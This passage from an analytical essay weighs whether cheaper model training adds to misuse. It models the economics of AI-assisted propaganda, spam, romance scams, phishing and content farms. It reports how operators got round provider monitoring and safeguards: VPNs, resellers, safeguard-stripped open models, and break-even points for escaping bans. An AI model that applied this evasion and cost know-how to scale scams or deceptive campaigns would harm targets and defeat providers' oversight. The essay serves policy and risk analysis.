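Unless equivalent weights are already online, the open-weights baseline is a forecast about what other people will release, and it supports the case for publishing that some people already want to make. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes companies that each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Similarly, two research groups with the same method could each publish it because they expect the other to, though neither would have done so if it had expected the other to hold back.

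Authors can partly check whether others would publish similar work anyway. They can look for groups working on the same problem, see which parts of the method are already public, and find out how quickly others reproduced similar work, as people did with GPT-2. Even if they correctly predict that a competitor would publish six months later, they are still responsible for the extra harm during those six months.

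A similar method or model also has to be a real substitute. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for a company to weaken its safeguards to a competitor's level without adding to misuse:

- Bad actors know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

The same conditions help in judging a training method. A technique described in an obscure thesis is technically public, but a spammer is much more likely to use it once it is a setting in a popular software package.

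Marginal-risk reasoning also faces the moral objection that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of a badly run virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first acceptable. That is clearly right for laboratories, because each one adds its own chance of an accident. Spam is often different, because a spammer who has one suitable model gains little from another like it.

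Misinformation that people spread in good faith is closer to the laboratory case. Williams and colleagues expect harm from accidents, such as bad health advice, to grow with the number of people using a model. If a developer releases a second unreliable chatbot and it attracts new users, more people will unknowingly post its mistakes, even though the first chatbot was just as unreliable. Pointing out that a similar model already exists is therefore a better defence against the charge of helping spammers than against the charge of spreading misinformation.

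### Missing evidence and missing benefits

Critics of openness can fairly object when people treat an unproven risk as a small one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open weights pose than closed ones.

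Finding no evidence of misuse is more reassuring when investigators would be likely to notice misuse if it occurred. Suppose there is a 50% chance that operators are misusing a model on a large scale. If investigators would detect such misuse 80% of the time and they find none, the chance falls to about 17%. If they would detect it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 49%. Open-weight models are closer to the second case because their developers cannot see what people do with them. Spam is easier to notice than covert propaganda because it has to reach people and get them to act, so a lack of evidence is more reassuring for spam.

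How much harm could occur during a delay also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, perhaps with pointless rules, and waiting while serious harm occurs. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on extreme harms such as biological weapons, for which waiting could be disastrous. A new wave of spam would do damage, but filters could adapt to it, so the case for gathering evidence first is stronger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends drawing evidence from modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as well as from past harm.

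Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps provide no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, or to account for what is lost by not releasing. The framework can therefore show that a method adds some risk, but not that researchers should withhold it. The 2025 safety report recommends weighing marginal risks against marginal benefits, and says there is no single correct answer because governments and institutions have different priorities.

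Benefits should be measured against the same baseline as risks. If the new fine-tuning method saves a spammer only $100 a run because open weights already exist, the same is true for a university. The university may still gain far more, since a laboratory that does 500 runs a year saves $50,000, while a spammer might need only one run. But comparing the benefits with a world without AI, and the harms with the open weights already online, will make almost any method look worth publishing.

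## When AI-written text saves a propagandist money

Testing Premise 2, that cost was holding bad actors back, requires knowing roughly what they pay for text. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated this for short social media posts of about 40 tokens, using reported pay and quotas at Russian troll farms (offices where paid staff post under false names). Musser compares three ways to produce the posts: staff write everything themselves, check the output of an API model, or check the output of a model that the operator runs on its own computers.

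### The break-even condition

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Suppose the writer instead prompts a language model and checks what comes back, which is α times as fast as writing. The wages for each output then come to w/(αL), and running the model costs a further IC, the inference cost. Only a share p of the outputs are usable, perhaps after a light edit, so the operator needs 1/p outputs on average to get one post. The language model saves money when

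(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Dividing both sides by w/L and rearranging gives

p > 1/α + IC × L/w

The last term is usually small, so AI-written text saves money roughly when the usable-output rate p exceeds 1/α, where α is the speed of checking relative to writing. If checking is six times as fast as writing, about one output in six has to be usable.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
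| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 | Job adverts and press reports |
| L | Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | 15 | Reported quotas |
| α | Speed of checking relative to writing | 2 to 10 | 6 | Studies of programmers using AI suggestions |
| IC | Cost of running the model once | $0.0006 to $0.024 | About $0.01 | API prices in 2023, with an allowance for operators who run their own model |

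The top of the wage range comes from adverts that the Internet Research Agency posted in 2014 and 2015, offering 40,000 roubles a month. The bottom comes from a reporter for the St Petersburg news site Fontanka, who in 2022 interviewed successfully for a job at a similar organisation, Cyber Front Z. Cyber Front Z expected staff to write 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. Internet Research Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts had to write only five or six tweets an hour.

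At the midpoints, a post by a human writer costs about 36 cents. Each output from the language model costs about 7 cents, of which 6 cents is the checker's pay. Dividing 7 by 36 gives a threshold of p = 0.19, so using the model saves money if more than roughly one output in five is usable.

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and got a higher average threshold of 0.25, with 95% of results between 0.12 and 0.51. The average is higher mainly because slow checking raises the threshold more than fast checking lowers it. The share of outputs that must be usable falls from half at α = 2 to a tenth at α = 10, and the average of 1/α over the whole range is about a fifth, compared with a sixth at the midpoint.

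The speed of checking is also the least certain input. Programmers may accept or reject suggested code faster or slower than a propagandist can judge whether a comment sounds like its supposed author. But this uncertainty matters only if p is very low. Musser cites an experiment in which 16 of 18 propaganda articles written by GPT-3 made the intended claim, a success rate of 89%. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and much better models are now free. For short posts, getting usable output is probably no longer much of an obstacle unless the model refuses the request.

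### How much an operator saves

Musser estimates that an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, or more than two-thirds of the cost of writing them, if 75% of the model's outputs were usable (p = 0.75). The 95% range is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mainly because wages and writing speeds are uncertain.

The average also hides a difference between the two Russian employers. Musser samples pay and quotas separately, although the lowest pay and the highest quota came from the same employer. When each employer's pay and quota are kept together, a comment at Cyber Front Z cost about 9 cents and a tweet at the Internet Research Agency about $1.10. With α, IC and p as before, the saving on 10 million posts would be around $600,000 for Cyber Front Z and $8.4 million for the Internet Research Agency. An operation that already pays badly for hurried comments has much less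 to gain from a language model than one that pays for more careful work.

Ten million posts is a lot, but plausible for a state. Musser estimates from the sizes of the files Twitter released on campaigns it had removed that, between October 2018 and December 2021, Twitter attributed about 17 million tweets each to operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia, 15 million to Turkey and 5 million to Russia. The true totals are probably higher, because Twitter released data only occasionally. Some of the posts would have cost almost nothing even without a language model, since many of the Saudi and Egyptian ones were automated quotations from the Quran.

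These figures support only part of premise 2. Writing cost money, and language models reduce that cost, but the cost had not stopped the operators in Twitter's data, who had posted millions of times without the models. Musser also takes the number of posts as given. At the midpoints, with p at 0.75, the same budget would buy nearly four times as many posts, but Kapoor and colleagues criticised the paper for leaving open whether anyone wants that many. The saving might matter more to a small group. With $10,000, the group could buy about 27,000 posts from human writers or 106,000 from a language model with a human checker, though it would still need somewhere to post them.

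### Putting in a 2026 price

Running a language model has become far cheaper since Musser wrote. In September 2026, OpenAI priced its cheapest new model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At those prices, a 40-token post costs $0.00002 to generate, and a 200-token prompt costs another $0.00002. OpenAI charged 120 times as much for GPT-4 output in 2023.

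A lower running cost makes little difference to an operator who still pays someone to check the output, because nearly all the remaining cost is the checker's pay. Cutting the running cost 500-fold, from Musser's midpoint of one cent to $0.00002, lowers the break-even p from 0.19 to 0.17. With p at 0.75, the saving on 10 million posts rises from $2.7 million to $2.8 million.

The most expensive models are a partial exception. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists OpenAI's flagship at $50 per million output tokens, or 0.2 cents for a post. If the model first wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost would be about 5 cents, nearly as much as the checking. But propagandists don't need a flagship model to write rude comments about politicians, and the same amount of reasoning from Luna would cost 0.05 cents.

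### Whether monitoring API users deters them

To model monitoring by an API provider, Musser adds λ, the chance that any one output leads to a ban, and P, the cost of a ban to the operator. Musser sets P at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. Monitoring therefore adds Pλ to the cost of each output, whether or not it is usable.

Suppose an operator wants 10 million usable posts and p is 0.75, so the model has to produce 13.3 million outputs. At the midpoints, a detection rate of 0.1% leads to about 13,000 bans, which cost $91,000, a small amount compared with the $2.7 million saved by using the model. A rate of 1% costs about $910,000. At about 3%, the bans cancel the whole saving, and the model is no cheaper than human writers. In Musser's simulations, this point averages 4%, with a 95% range from 0.9% to 12%.

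The model assumes that each ban costs the operator the same amount because the last replacement account is as easy to open as the first. That becomes doubtful at these rates, since a 3% detection rate implies around 400,000 bans. If the provider asks for a phone number or proof of identity, the operator could run out of ways to sign up long before the wages reached $2.7 million. But catching even 3% of outputs one at a time would be hard. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Musser's plain-language summary, describes a 10% detection rate as extremely difficult to achieve.

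All this assumes that the only alternative is to hire writers. If the operator can download an open-weight model instead, the deterrent largely disappears. Let the API model's usable-output rate be p₁ and the open model's p₂. The operator stays with the API only while

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The right-hand side is the cost of an output multiplied by the API model's proportional advantage. With p₁ at 0.75 and p₂ at 0.70, the operator switches once the detection rate passes about 0.07%, or one output in 1,350. Switching adds only about $67,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, and further monitoring cannot increase that amount. If the two models are equally good, the only cost of switching is any expense of setting up the open one.

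Musser's summary gives a larger figure for this example, $740,000 on average with a 95% range up to $3 million. These numbers do not fit the paper's formula, which gives at most about $930,000 with every input at its most expensive. Musser writes elsewhere that the added cost would be under $250,000 for a somewhat larger gap between the models. The smaller figures are more consistent with the rest of the paper, and they strengthen its conclusion that monitoring has little effect on cost when a good open model is available.

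At least one operation has behaved roughly as the formula predicts. CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites. The security company Recorded Future found evidence that it runs its own copies of Meta's Llama 3, with the safeguards removed, instead of relying on Western AI services. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies two such versions that the network probably uses, both with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

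Other operators have stayed with monitored services despite the free alternatives. In August 2026, OpenAI described a group of accounts, very likely Russian, that used ChatGPT to write comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs to hide their location. They also told ChatGPT to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another probably Russian operation that came back after an earlier ban and seemed to be writing video prompts for other companies' models.

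OpenAI can see only the operators who use its products, so these cases don't show how many have switched. They do suggest that some operators consider a ban a small enough penalty to tolerate, or like ChatGPT enough to risk one. Monitoring may also cost operators more than Musser's P, which is based on the time needed to get back into the service. When OpenAI publishes its findings, social media companies may find the operator's accounts on their own platforms, and losing a network that took a year to build would cost far more than two hours' pay.

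### Whether to fine-tune, train or use what is free

An operator who wants to avoid monitoring can pay a fixed cost for a private model. Musser considers a $600 fine-tune that makes a free model's output usable 85% of the time. Compared with an equally good API model that has a 0.1% detection rate, the fine-tune pays for itself after about 130,000 posts, with a 95% range from 38,000 to 420,000. In a similar scenario in the same paper, the figure is about 250,000. Both would be small campaigns by the standards of the Twitter data. The break-even points are this low because each ban costs the operator $6.84, so the fine-tune costs as much as about 88 bans.

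Training a model from scratch makes much less financial sense. Musser uses a $4.6 million estimate of GPT-3's training cost and generously assumes that every output would be usable. Even then, training from scratch becomes cheaper than the $600 fine-tune only after about 410 million posts, with a 95% range of 82 million to 1.1 billion. One study estimates that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but Musser points out that many separate officials write them, and none of those officials would gain much from paying for a model.

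Premise 1 is about cheaper building, so it matters how these results change when the training cost falls. Musser did not vary it. The figures below come from putting other prices into Musser's equation at the midpoints, and are not Musser's own. The number of posts needed to recover the cost of training is

n = (training cost − $600) / [(w/(αL) + IC) × (1/p₂ − 1/p₁)]

where p₁ is now the usable-output rate of the operator's own model, set at 1.0, and p₂ is that of the fine-tuned free one.

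| Cost of training | Posts to break even if the free model's p is 0.85 | Posts to break even if the free model's p is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 million | 370 million | 1.2 billion |
| $460,000 | 37 million | 120 million |
| $46,000 | 3.6 million | 12 million |
| $4,600 | 320,000 | 1.1 million |

The first column shows that making training a hundred times cheaper lowers the break-even point from 370 million posts to 3.6 million. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen by more than that. Nine of the ten countries in Musser's list had posted more than 3.6 million times on Twitter in a little over three years. This is probably the strongest argument from the model for worrying about a paper on cheap pretraining.

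The financial incentive is weaker than it looks, partly because a model can break even while saving little. For a campaign of 17 million posts, the size of Serbia's, a perfect model costing $46,000 would save about $167,000 compared with the fine-tuned free model, or 12% of the cost of producing the text. The calculation leaves out the salaries of people who can train a model, which would use up some of that saving.

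An operator would also need a long time to recover the cost of training a private model. At the rate in the Twitter data, Russia's operations would take more than two years to post 3.6 million times. As Musser says, anyone who trains a private model is betting that no better free one will appear before it has paid for itself. That would be a very poor bet now that the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones.

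When the free model's usable-output rate rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the break-even number of posts more than triples (second column). If a free model is just as good as the trained one and needs no fine-tuning, training saves the operator nothing on any post, so it isn't worth paying for even if a method cuts its cost from $46,000 to $46.

Cheaper training therefore matters to a propagandist only when it produces a model that suits the job better than existing free ones, regardless of who pays for it. A private model might still have an advantage in a language that free models handle badly, or for a style that fine-tuning can't teach. Propagandists don't need to train their own model to avoid refusals, since people already give away copies of good models with the safeguards removed. The CopyCop network seems to have used modified copies of a free model, even though Russian military intelligence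 reportedly helped to fund its computers.

### What the cost model leaves out

Musser acknowledges that maintaining fake accounts, the largest expense left out of the analysis, often costs more than the writing. If writing is 10% of a budget, a language model that cuts writing costs by 74%, the saving at the midpoints with p at 0.75, reduces the total by only about 7%.

Some operators still pay for work that a model could apparently do. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives ran. Local recruits, who seem not to have known whom they were working for, produced much of what the centre published. The operatives also used ChatGPT, but original research by local staff may have given the centre credibility that generated articles would not have.

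Language models could reduce these other costs too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts used to ask ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. These savings could eventually exceed the savings on writing.

The wages and quotas are almost all Russian. The saving rises and falls with pay, but the threshold doesn't change much, because the same wage appears on both sides of the condition. The model fits bulk spam less well, because a spammer who sends everyone the same template spends almost nothing on writing.

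Musser also counts savings but not improvements in quality, such as the better English and more varied wording that Goldstein and colleagues predicted, and so may understate how much propagandists gain from AI. But this does not show that they gain from cheaper training, since the free models already write fluent English.

Operators may not choose the cheapest method. Musser notes that Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology existed, and suggests that ease of use may influence them more than capability. A department head who gains status from having a large staff could even have a reason to avoid language models. Contractors who run campaigns for a fee have more reason to cut costs. The break-even points are therefore poor predictions of when a particular group will change its methods. These differing motives may also explain why some groups still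 use ChatGPT.

The assumption that a person checks every output is the most likely to be out of date. In 2023, Musser thought full automation was unlikely for most campaigns, except those meant only to distract. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examined small models running on ordinary hardware in manual, semi-automated and potentially automated operations. AI agents can now also do more of a campaign's work besides writing.

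If no one checks the posts, generating 10 million of them at Luna's price would cost about $200, plus the cost of the prompts, compared with $3.6 million for human writers. The fall in running costs matters here because those costs are no longer small beside a checker's wages. But training a private model becomes even less attractive if a free one can also run unattended. Unusable outputs cost almost nothing to replace, so on the assumptions in the table's first column, a $46,000 model would need to generate nearly 13 billion posts to pay for itself.

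The one exception would be if operators could trust a specially trained model, but no other, to run unattended. That model would save the entire cost of checking, and the $46,000 would pay off after roughly 635,000 posts. A new training method that made unattended use possible would be a real concern, although some operators apparently trust free models already.

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of CopyCop's websites and used a language model to search them for traces of the instructions given to the model that wrote them. The search flagged 238 articles, or 9%. In some, the writer claimed to be an expert with over 30 years of experience, and others contained stray English phrases. One article ended with a ten-point checklist in which the model that wrote it confirmed that it had condemned the French president and spoken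 positively of Putin. Anyone who had read the article before publication would surely have removed the list.

The operators seem to have decided that checking wasn't worth the money, which is the right choice in an economic model that counts only production costs. But the mistakes gave investigators direct evidence of how the network worked. Icard and colleagues tested which language models were responsible by having several rewrite the articles, since a model tends to change machine-written text less than human writing. The results supported Recorded Future's identification of Llama 3 and suggested that the network had also used models from the French company Mistral.

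## Evidence from spam, scams and content farms

Cheaper writing may not change much for bulk spammers, who can send everyone the same template. People have also confused three claims about spam since chatbots arrived: that AI writes more of it, that there is more of it, and that it harms more people. AI could be writing more of the spam even if neither the total amount nor the number of people harmed has risen.

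### From mailing list to payment

A spam campaign starts with a list of addresses. Mail servers have to accept the emails, filters have to let them into inboxes, and some recipients have to click on a link and pay. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured most of these steps. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to point to their own copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy recorded visits and attempts to buy, but collected no card details.

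| Step | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

Kanich and colleagues found one sale for every 12.4 million emails. They could not tell how many emails reached an inbox overall, but in their test accounts Gmail let through about 7 in every 100,000 and Hotmail let through none.

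The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. A spammer advertising someone else's pharmacy usually kept about half, or $1,366 here. Hiring a botnet to send the emails cost a little under $80 per million, or about $27,800 for the whole campaign. If a writer spent four hours on the template at $5 an hour, free text would have cut the spammer's loss from $26,454 to $26,434.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners ran the campaign themselves and so paid only for programmers. Spending $20 on writing would still have been trivial for them. Storm's software already varied the wording by filling gaps in a template from lists of words, so that no two emails matched. A language model could do this more naturally, which might get more emails past spam filters and persuade more recipients to click. But even if it doubled sales, the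 spammer's share would be about a tenth of the price of hired delivery.

Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and the figures are old, but they still cast some doubt on premise 2, that cost was holding bad actors back. One estimate from the time put worldwide spam at more than 120 billion messages a day, sent without language models.

Payment was a much tighter constraint. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica watches and software to see where the money went. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. A spammer who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar, but replacing a bank took days or weeks, and few banks would take the business.

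Cheaper text doesn't help spammers collect payment, but collecting it is probably easier now for scammers who don't sell goods by card. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scams that took payment by bank transfer, digital wallet and cryptocurrency.

### Scams that need a conversation

Writing costs far more in a scam that depends on conversation. Someone who pretends to need help moving a fortune out of a country may exchange emails with a target for weeks, and most targets realise what is happening before they pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats each conversation as a bet. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation with someone who never pays. Talking to everyone makes money only if

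d > C / (G + C)

If each conversation costs a scammer $15 and a victim pays $2,000, the scammer's net gain per victim, G, is $1,985, and the scam makes a profit only if more than 0.75% of the people who reply pay.

Herley explains why scam emails are so implausible. In one online collection of them, 51% mentioned Nigeria, a country that many people already associated with this kind of fraud. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, so the scammer loses little when sensible people delete it. The people who still reply are the most gullible, and the scammer saves the time-consuming conversations for them.

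An invented example shows how a language model could change this. A scammer sends a million emails for $80. A far-fetched version draws 100 replies, 4 of which eventually lead to payments of $2,000 each. A more plausible version draws 10,000 replies and 20 such payments. Each conversation costs $15 with a human worker (three hours at $5 an hour) and $0.10 with a language model. The $0.10 is a generous estimate, since at GPT-6 Luna's prices, writing 100 short messages and rereading 5,000 tokens of the conversation each time would cost about 5 cents.

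| Email | Victims | Profit with human workers | Profit with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 4 | $6,420 | $7,910 |
| Plausible | 20 | −$110,080 | $38,920 |

Only the far-fetched email makes money when the scammer uses human workers. Switching to a language model lets the scammer earn about six times as much by sending the plausible email instead, and the number of victims rises from 4 to 20, because the cost of text is no longer holding the scammer back.

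It would also weaken the defence Herley recommends, sending scammers fake replies to waste their time. Handling ten thousand fake replies would cost the scammer $150,000 in wages if people did it, but only $1,000 in fees if a model did.

The example assumes that the model is as persuasive as a person and that collecting the money is free. Herley points out that emptying bank accounts means recruiting and managing "mules", who move stolen money. If a person also has to take over before each payment, the scammer saves less but still avoids paying for thousands of conversations that bring in no money.

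### Chatbots in working scams

In a recent case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, behind a romance scam it calls "Date Bait". The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media adverts for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men with interests such as golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It sent the men to Telegram, a messaging app, where human workers using ChatGPT, along with more automated messages, pressed them to make larger and larger payments.

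The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI concluded that targeted advertising seemed to be a key driver of engagement. Across the scams it has studied, it judged that the distribution method affects success however much the scammers use AI. It also called its evidence too fragmentary for reliable comparisons, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect. The judgement fits the economics, since the adverts brought in the people that the cheap conversation could work on.

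The second case was much larger. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used Anthropic's model Claude to run over 4,700 fake personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Sending that many by hand, at one message a minute, would have taken almost 500 people working 40 hours a week. The users paid for coins to keep chatting.

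The studio still recruited about one real person for every three AI characters. These recruits made the live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the app was genuine. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to send.

Both cases support premise 2 for conversation. The studio seems unlikely to have hired 500 typists for the same job, although romance scams are much older than chatbots and some employ large staffs. Neither operation needed a cheaper way to build a model, because both used closed models from leading companies. The studio got around Anthropic's restrictions by buying access through resellers. The user count measures reach rather than losses, since some of the 25,000 may have spent nothing and some might otherwise have met a human scammer.

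### How much spam AI writes

The best measurement for email comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a company that sells email security. They ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. But hardly any spammers can have used language models before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so anything that a detector flagged in earlier emails was almost certainly a false alarm. This gave the researchers a false-alarm rate for each detector. They also tested the detectors on emails that they had generated themselves, to see how many each one missed. With both error rates, the true share s can be estimated from the share flagged:

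s = (f − e) / (t − e)

where f is the share of emails flagged, e is the false-alarm rate and t is the share of AI-written emails that the detector catches. For example, if a detector flags 50% of emails, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, the true share is about 55%. A cautious detector therefore tends to give an underestimate.

Using their most precise detector, the researchers found that AI was writing at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. Channel Insider reported that the figure was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get an employee to send money. The fraudster has to know whom to impersonate and who can approve a payment, so writing is probably a smaller part of the work than it is in spam.

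*SoK* (2025), a review of phishing with language models, cites a much higher figure from the security company KnowBe4, which claims that 82% of phishing emails involve AI. These numbers could all be right, since phishing is a different category from the other two. But the Barracuda study is the more credible guide to how common AI-written email is, because it includes a check against emails from before ChatGPT.

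The finding is strong evidence that AI writes a larger share of spam than it used to, but it doesn't show that the total has grown. If spammers sent 100 emails before ChatGPT and 100 afterwards, AI could have written 51 of the later ones without any increase in spam. The finding also doesn't show how many emails got past filters, because the sample includes only emails that Barracuda caught. AI may have written a larger or smaller share of the ones it missed.

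"AI-written" also covers a wide range of uses. The researchers found spammers using models to polish emails and to produce several versions of the same message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes, and that attackers seemed to be testing which wordings got past defences and attracted clicks, as marketers do with adverts. An email can count as AI-written even if the spammer only spent a minute having a chatbot correct a template, which saves hardly any money.

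*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, was not worried by the 51% figure as long as AI-generated spam remained text. That seems reasonable for bulk email, where Storm had automated variation long before. His view is less reassuring about conversations, which a sample of emails mostly misses.

The detectors do not identify which model wrote an email. The share of AI-written spam would look the same whether spammers used free chatbot accounts or ran open-weight models themselves. The study therefore cannot link the rise in AI-written spam to cheaper training or to the release of any particular model.

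### Do AI-written phishing emails work better?

Controlled trials can at least measure clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports on emails sent to 101 recruited participants. Spear phishing targets a particular person using details about them. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger trial in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which involved about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training.

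| Email | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% clicked | 3.9% clicked |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 54% | 24.2% |

In the 2024 trial, emails that AI wrote with some human help got 56%. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on 54% would be around 20 percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to show that personalised emails beat the generic ones, but not whether AI did as well as human experts. The larger trial found a wide gap in favour of people.

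The comparison with generic emails also mixes up two changes, since the AI emails were both machine-written and personalised. Czybik and colleagues separated the two by testing generic emails written by people and by a language model. Personalised emails did better than both by about the same margin, so the benefit came from using details about the recipient, not from having a model write the text. If that holds outside the university, the polishing that Barracuda found in spam may bring in few extra clicks.

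Phishing emails written by people also did better in an earlier trial. According to Czybik and colleagues, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested 112 people and found click rates of up to 44% for emails written by GPT-4 and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological manipulation techniques.

Language models make it cheap to research the person receiving an email. Czybik and colleagues' software searched the web for each email address and downloaded the first five results. One model picked out the information about the person and wrote a short profile, and another used the profile to write the email. The software used only open-weight models that the team ran on its own computers, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Each email cost about $0.03, which came to about $0.30 per click. If a person took half an hour over each email at $5 an hour,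 a click would cost about $10, even with the higher success rate.

Three cents is very little for an attack on a company, but it is 375 times the price that Kanich and colleagues gave for delivering a bulk email. At that price, personalising all of Storm's pharmacy emails would have cost more than $10 million, while the sales they produced totalled $2,731.88. Even with GPT-6 Luna, reading five long web pages for each target would cost about 0.2 cents, or 25 times as much as delivery. AI personalisation therefore makes sense for scams that can take a lot of money from each victim, but not for selling pills to everyone on a list.

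*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the published version of the 2024 trial, calculates that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. This figure comes from an economic analysis, not from scammers' accounts, and depends on how many clicks earn money. Click rates from trials also don't transfer well to real spam. About 0.013% of the Storm emails that mail servers accepted led to a visit, compared with 3.9% for generic emails at the university.

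Defenders can use the same models. In that trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, correctly classified 97.25% of 381 emails and never mistook a legitimate email for phishing. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. A filter with that rate would be useless because it would hide real mail every day.

The trials make premise 3, that bad actors get more or better text in front of people, plausible for targeted phishing, but they do not measure harm. After clicking, a victim still has to enter a password or send money, and banks and employers can sometimes stop the payment. To show that more people are losing money because of AI, researchers would need to follow real attacks through to losses and compare those that used AI with those that didn't.

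### Content farms

Content farms, websites that publish large numbers of pages to earn money from adverts, depend more on the cost of text than email spammers do, because each page needs its own text to appear in different searches, while a spammer can reuse a template. Suppose adverts earn $5 per thousand visits. A page that a freelancer writes for $5 needs a thousand visits to break even. A 1,000-token page by GPT-6 Luna costs $0.0005, so the revenue from one visit covers ten such pages. Pages that nobody would have paid a person to write become worth publishing, as expected under premise 2.

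NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, had identified 49 AI-generated news sites in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. A few exist to spread state propaganda rather than to sell adverts. Some of the increase may come from better searching. Some of the sites may also have replaced content farms that employed human writers, so the count is good evidence of more AI-written junk but weaker evidence of more junk overall.

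Whether anyone reads these pages depends largely on search engines. In March 2024, Google widened its spam policy to cover pages produced in bulk to manipulate search rankings, whether a person or a machine writes them. The following month, it said its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. Google measured this itself, and the figure includes human-written pages. Still, such filtering makes a count of sites weak evidence about premise 3. If a farm spends a few dollars to publish ten times as many pages and Google hides nine-tenths of them, readers see no more junk than before.

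## Evidence from influence operations and persuasion experiments

Some AI content farms work for a government instead of for advertisers. One of them, DC Weekly, began using a language model after two years of publishing, so researchers could compare a real propaganda site before and after it adopted AI.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site, with journalists who did not exist. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. Most of its articles were meant to make the site look genuine so that people would trust the occasional invented story, usually about corruption in Ukraine. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

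Until September 20, the site copied articles from other outlets, mostly the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. The operators changed little besides the name of the source. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere the same day. One article from the first day contained a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3. Other articles contained notes that the text favoured Trump or took a cynical tone about NATO. Some notes included a score for the original story's importance, so the operators were probably using the model to choose stories as well as to rewrite them.

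After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative.

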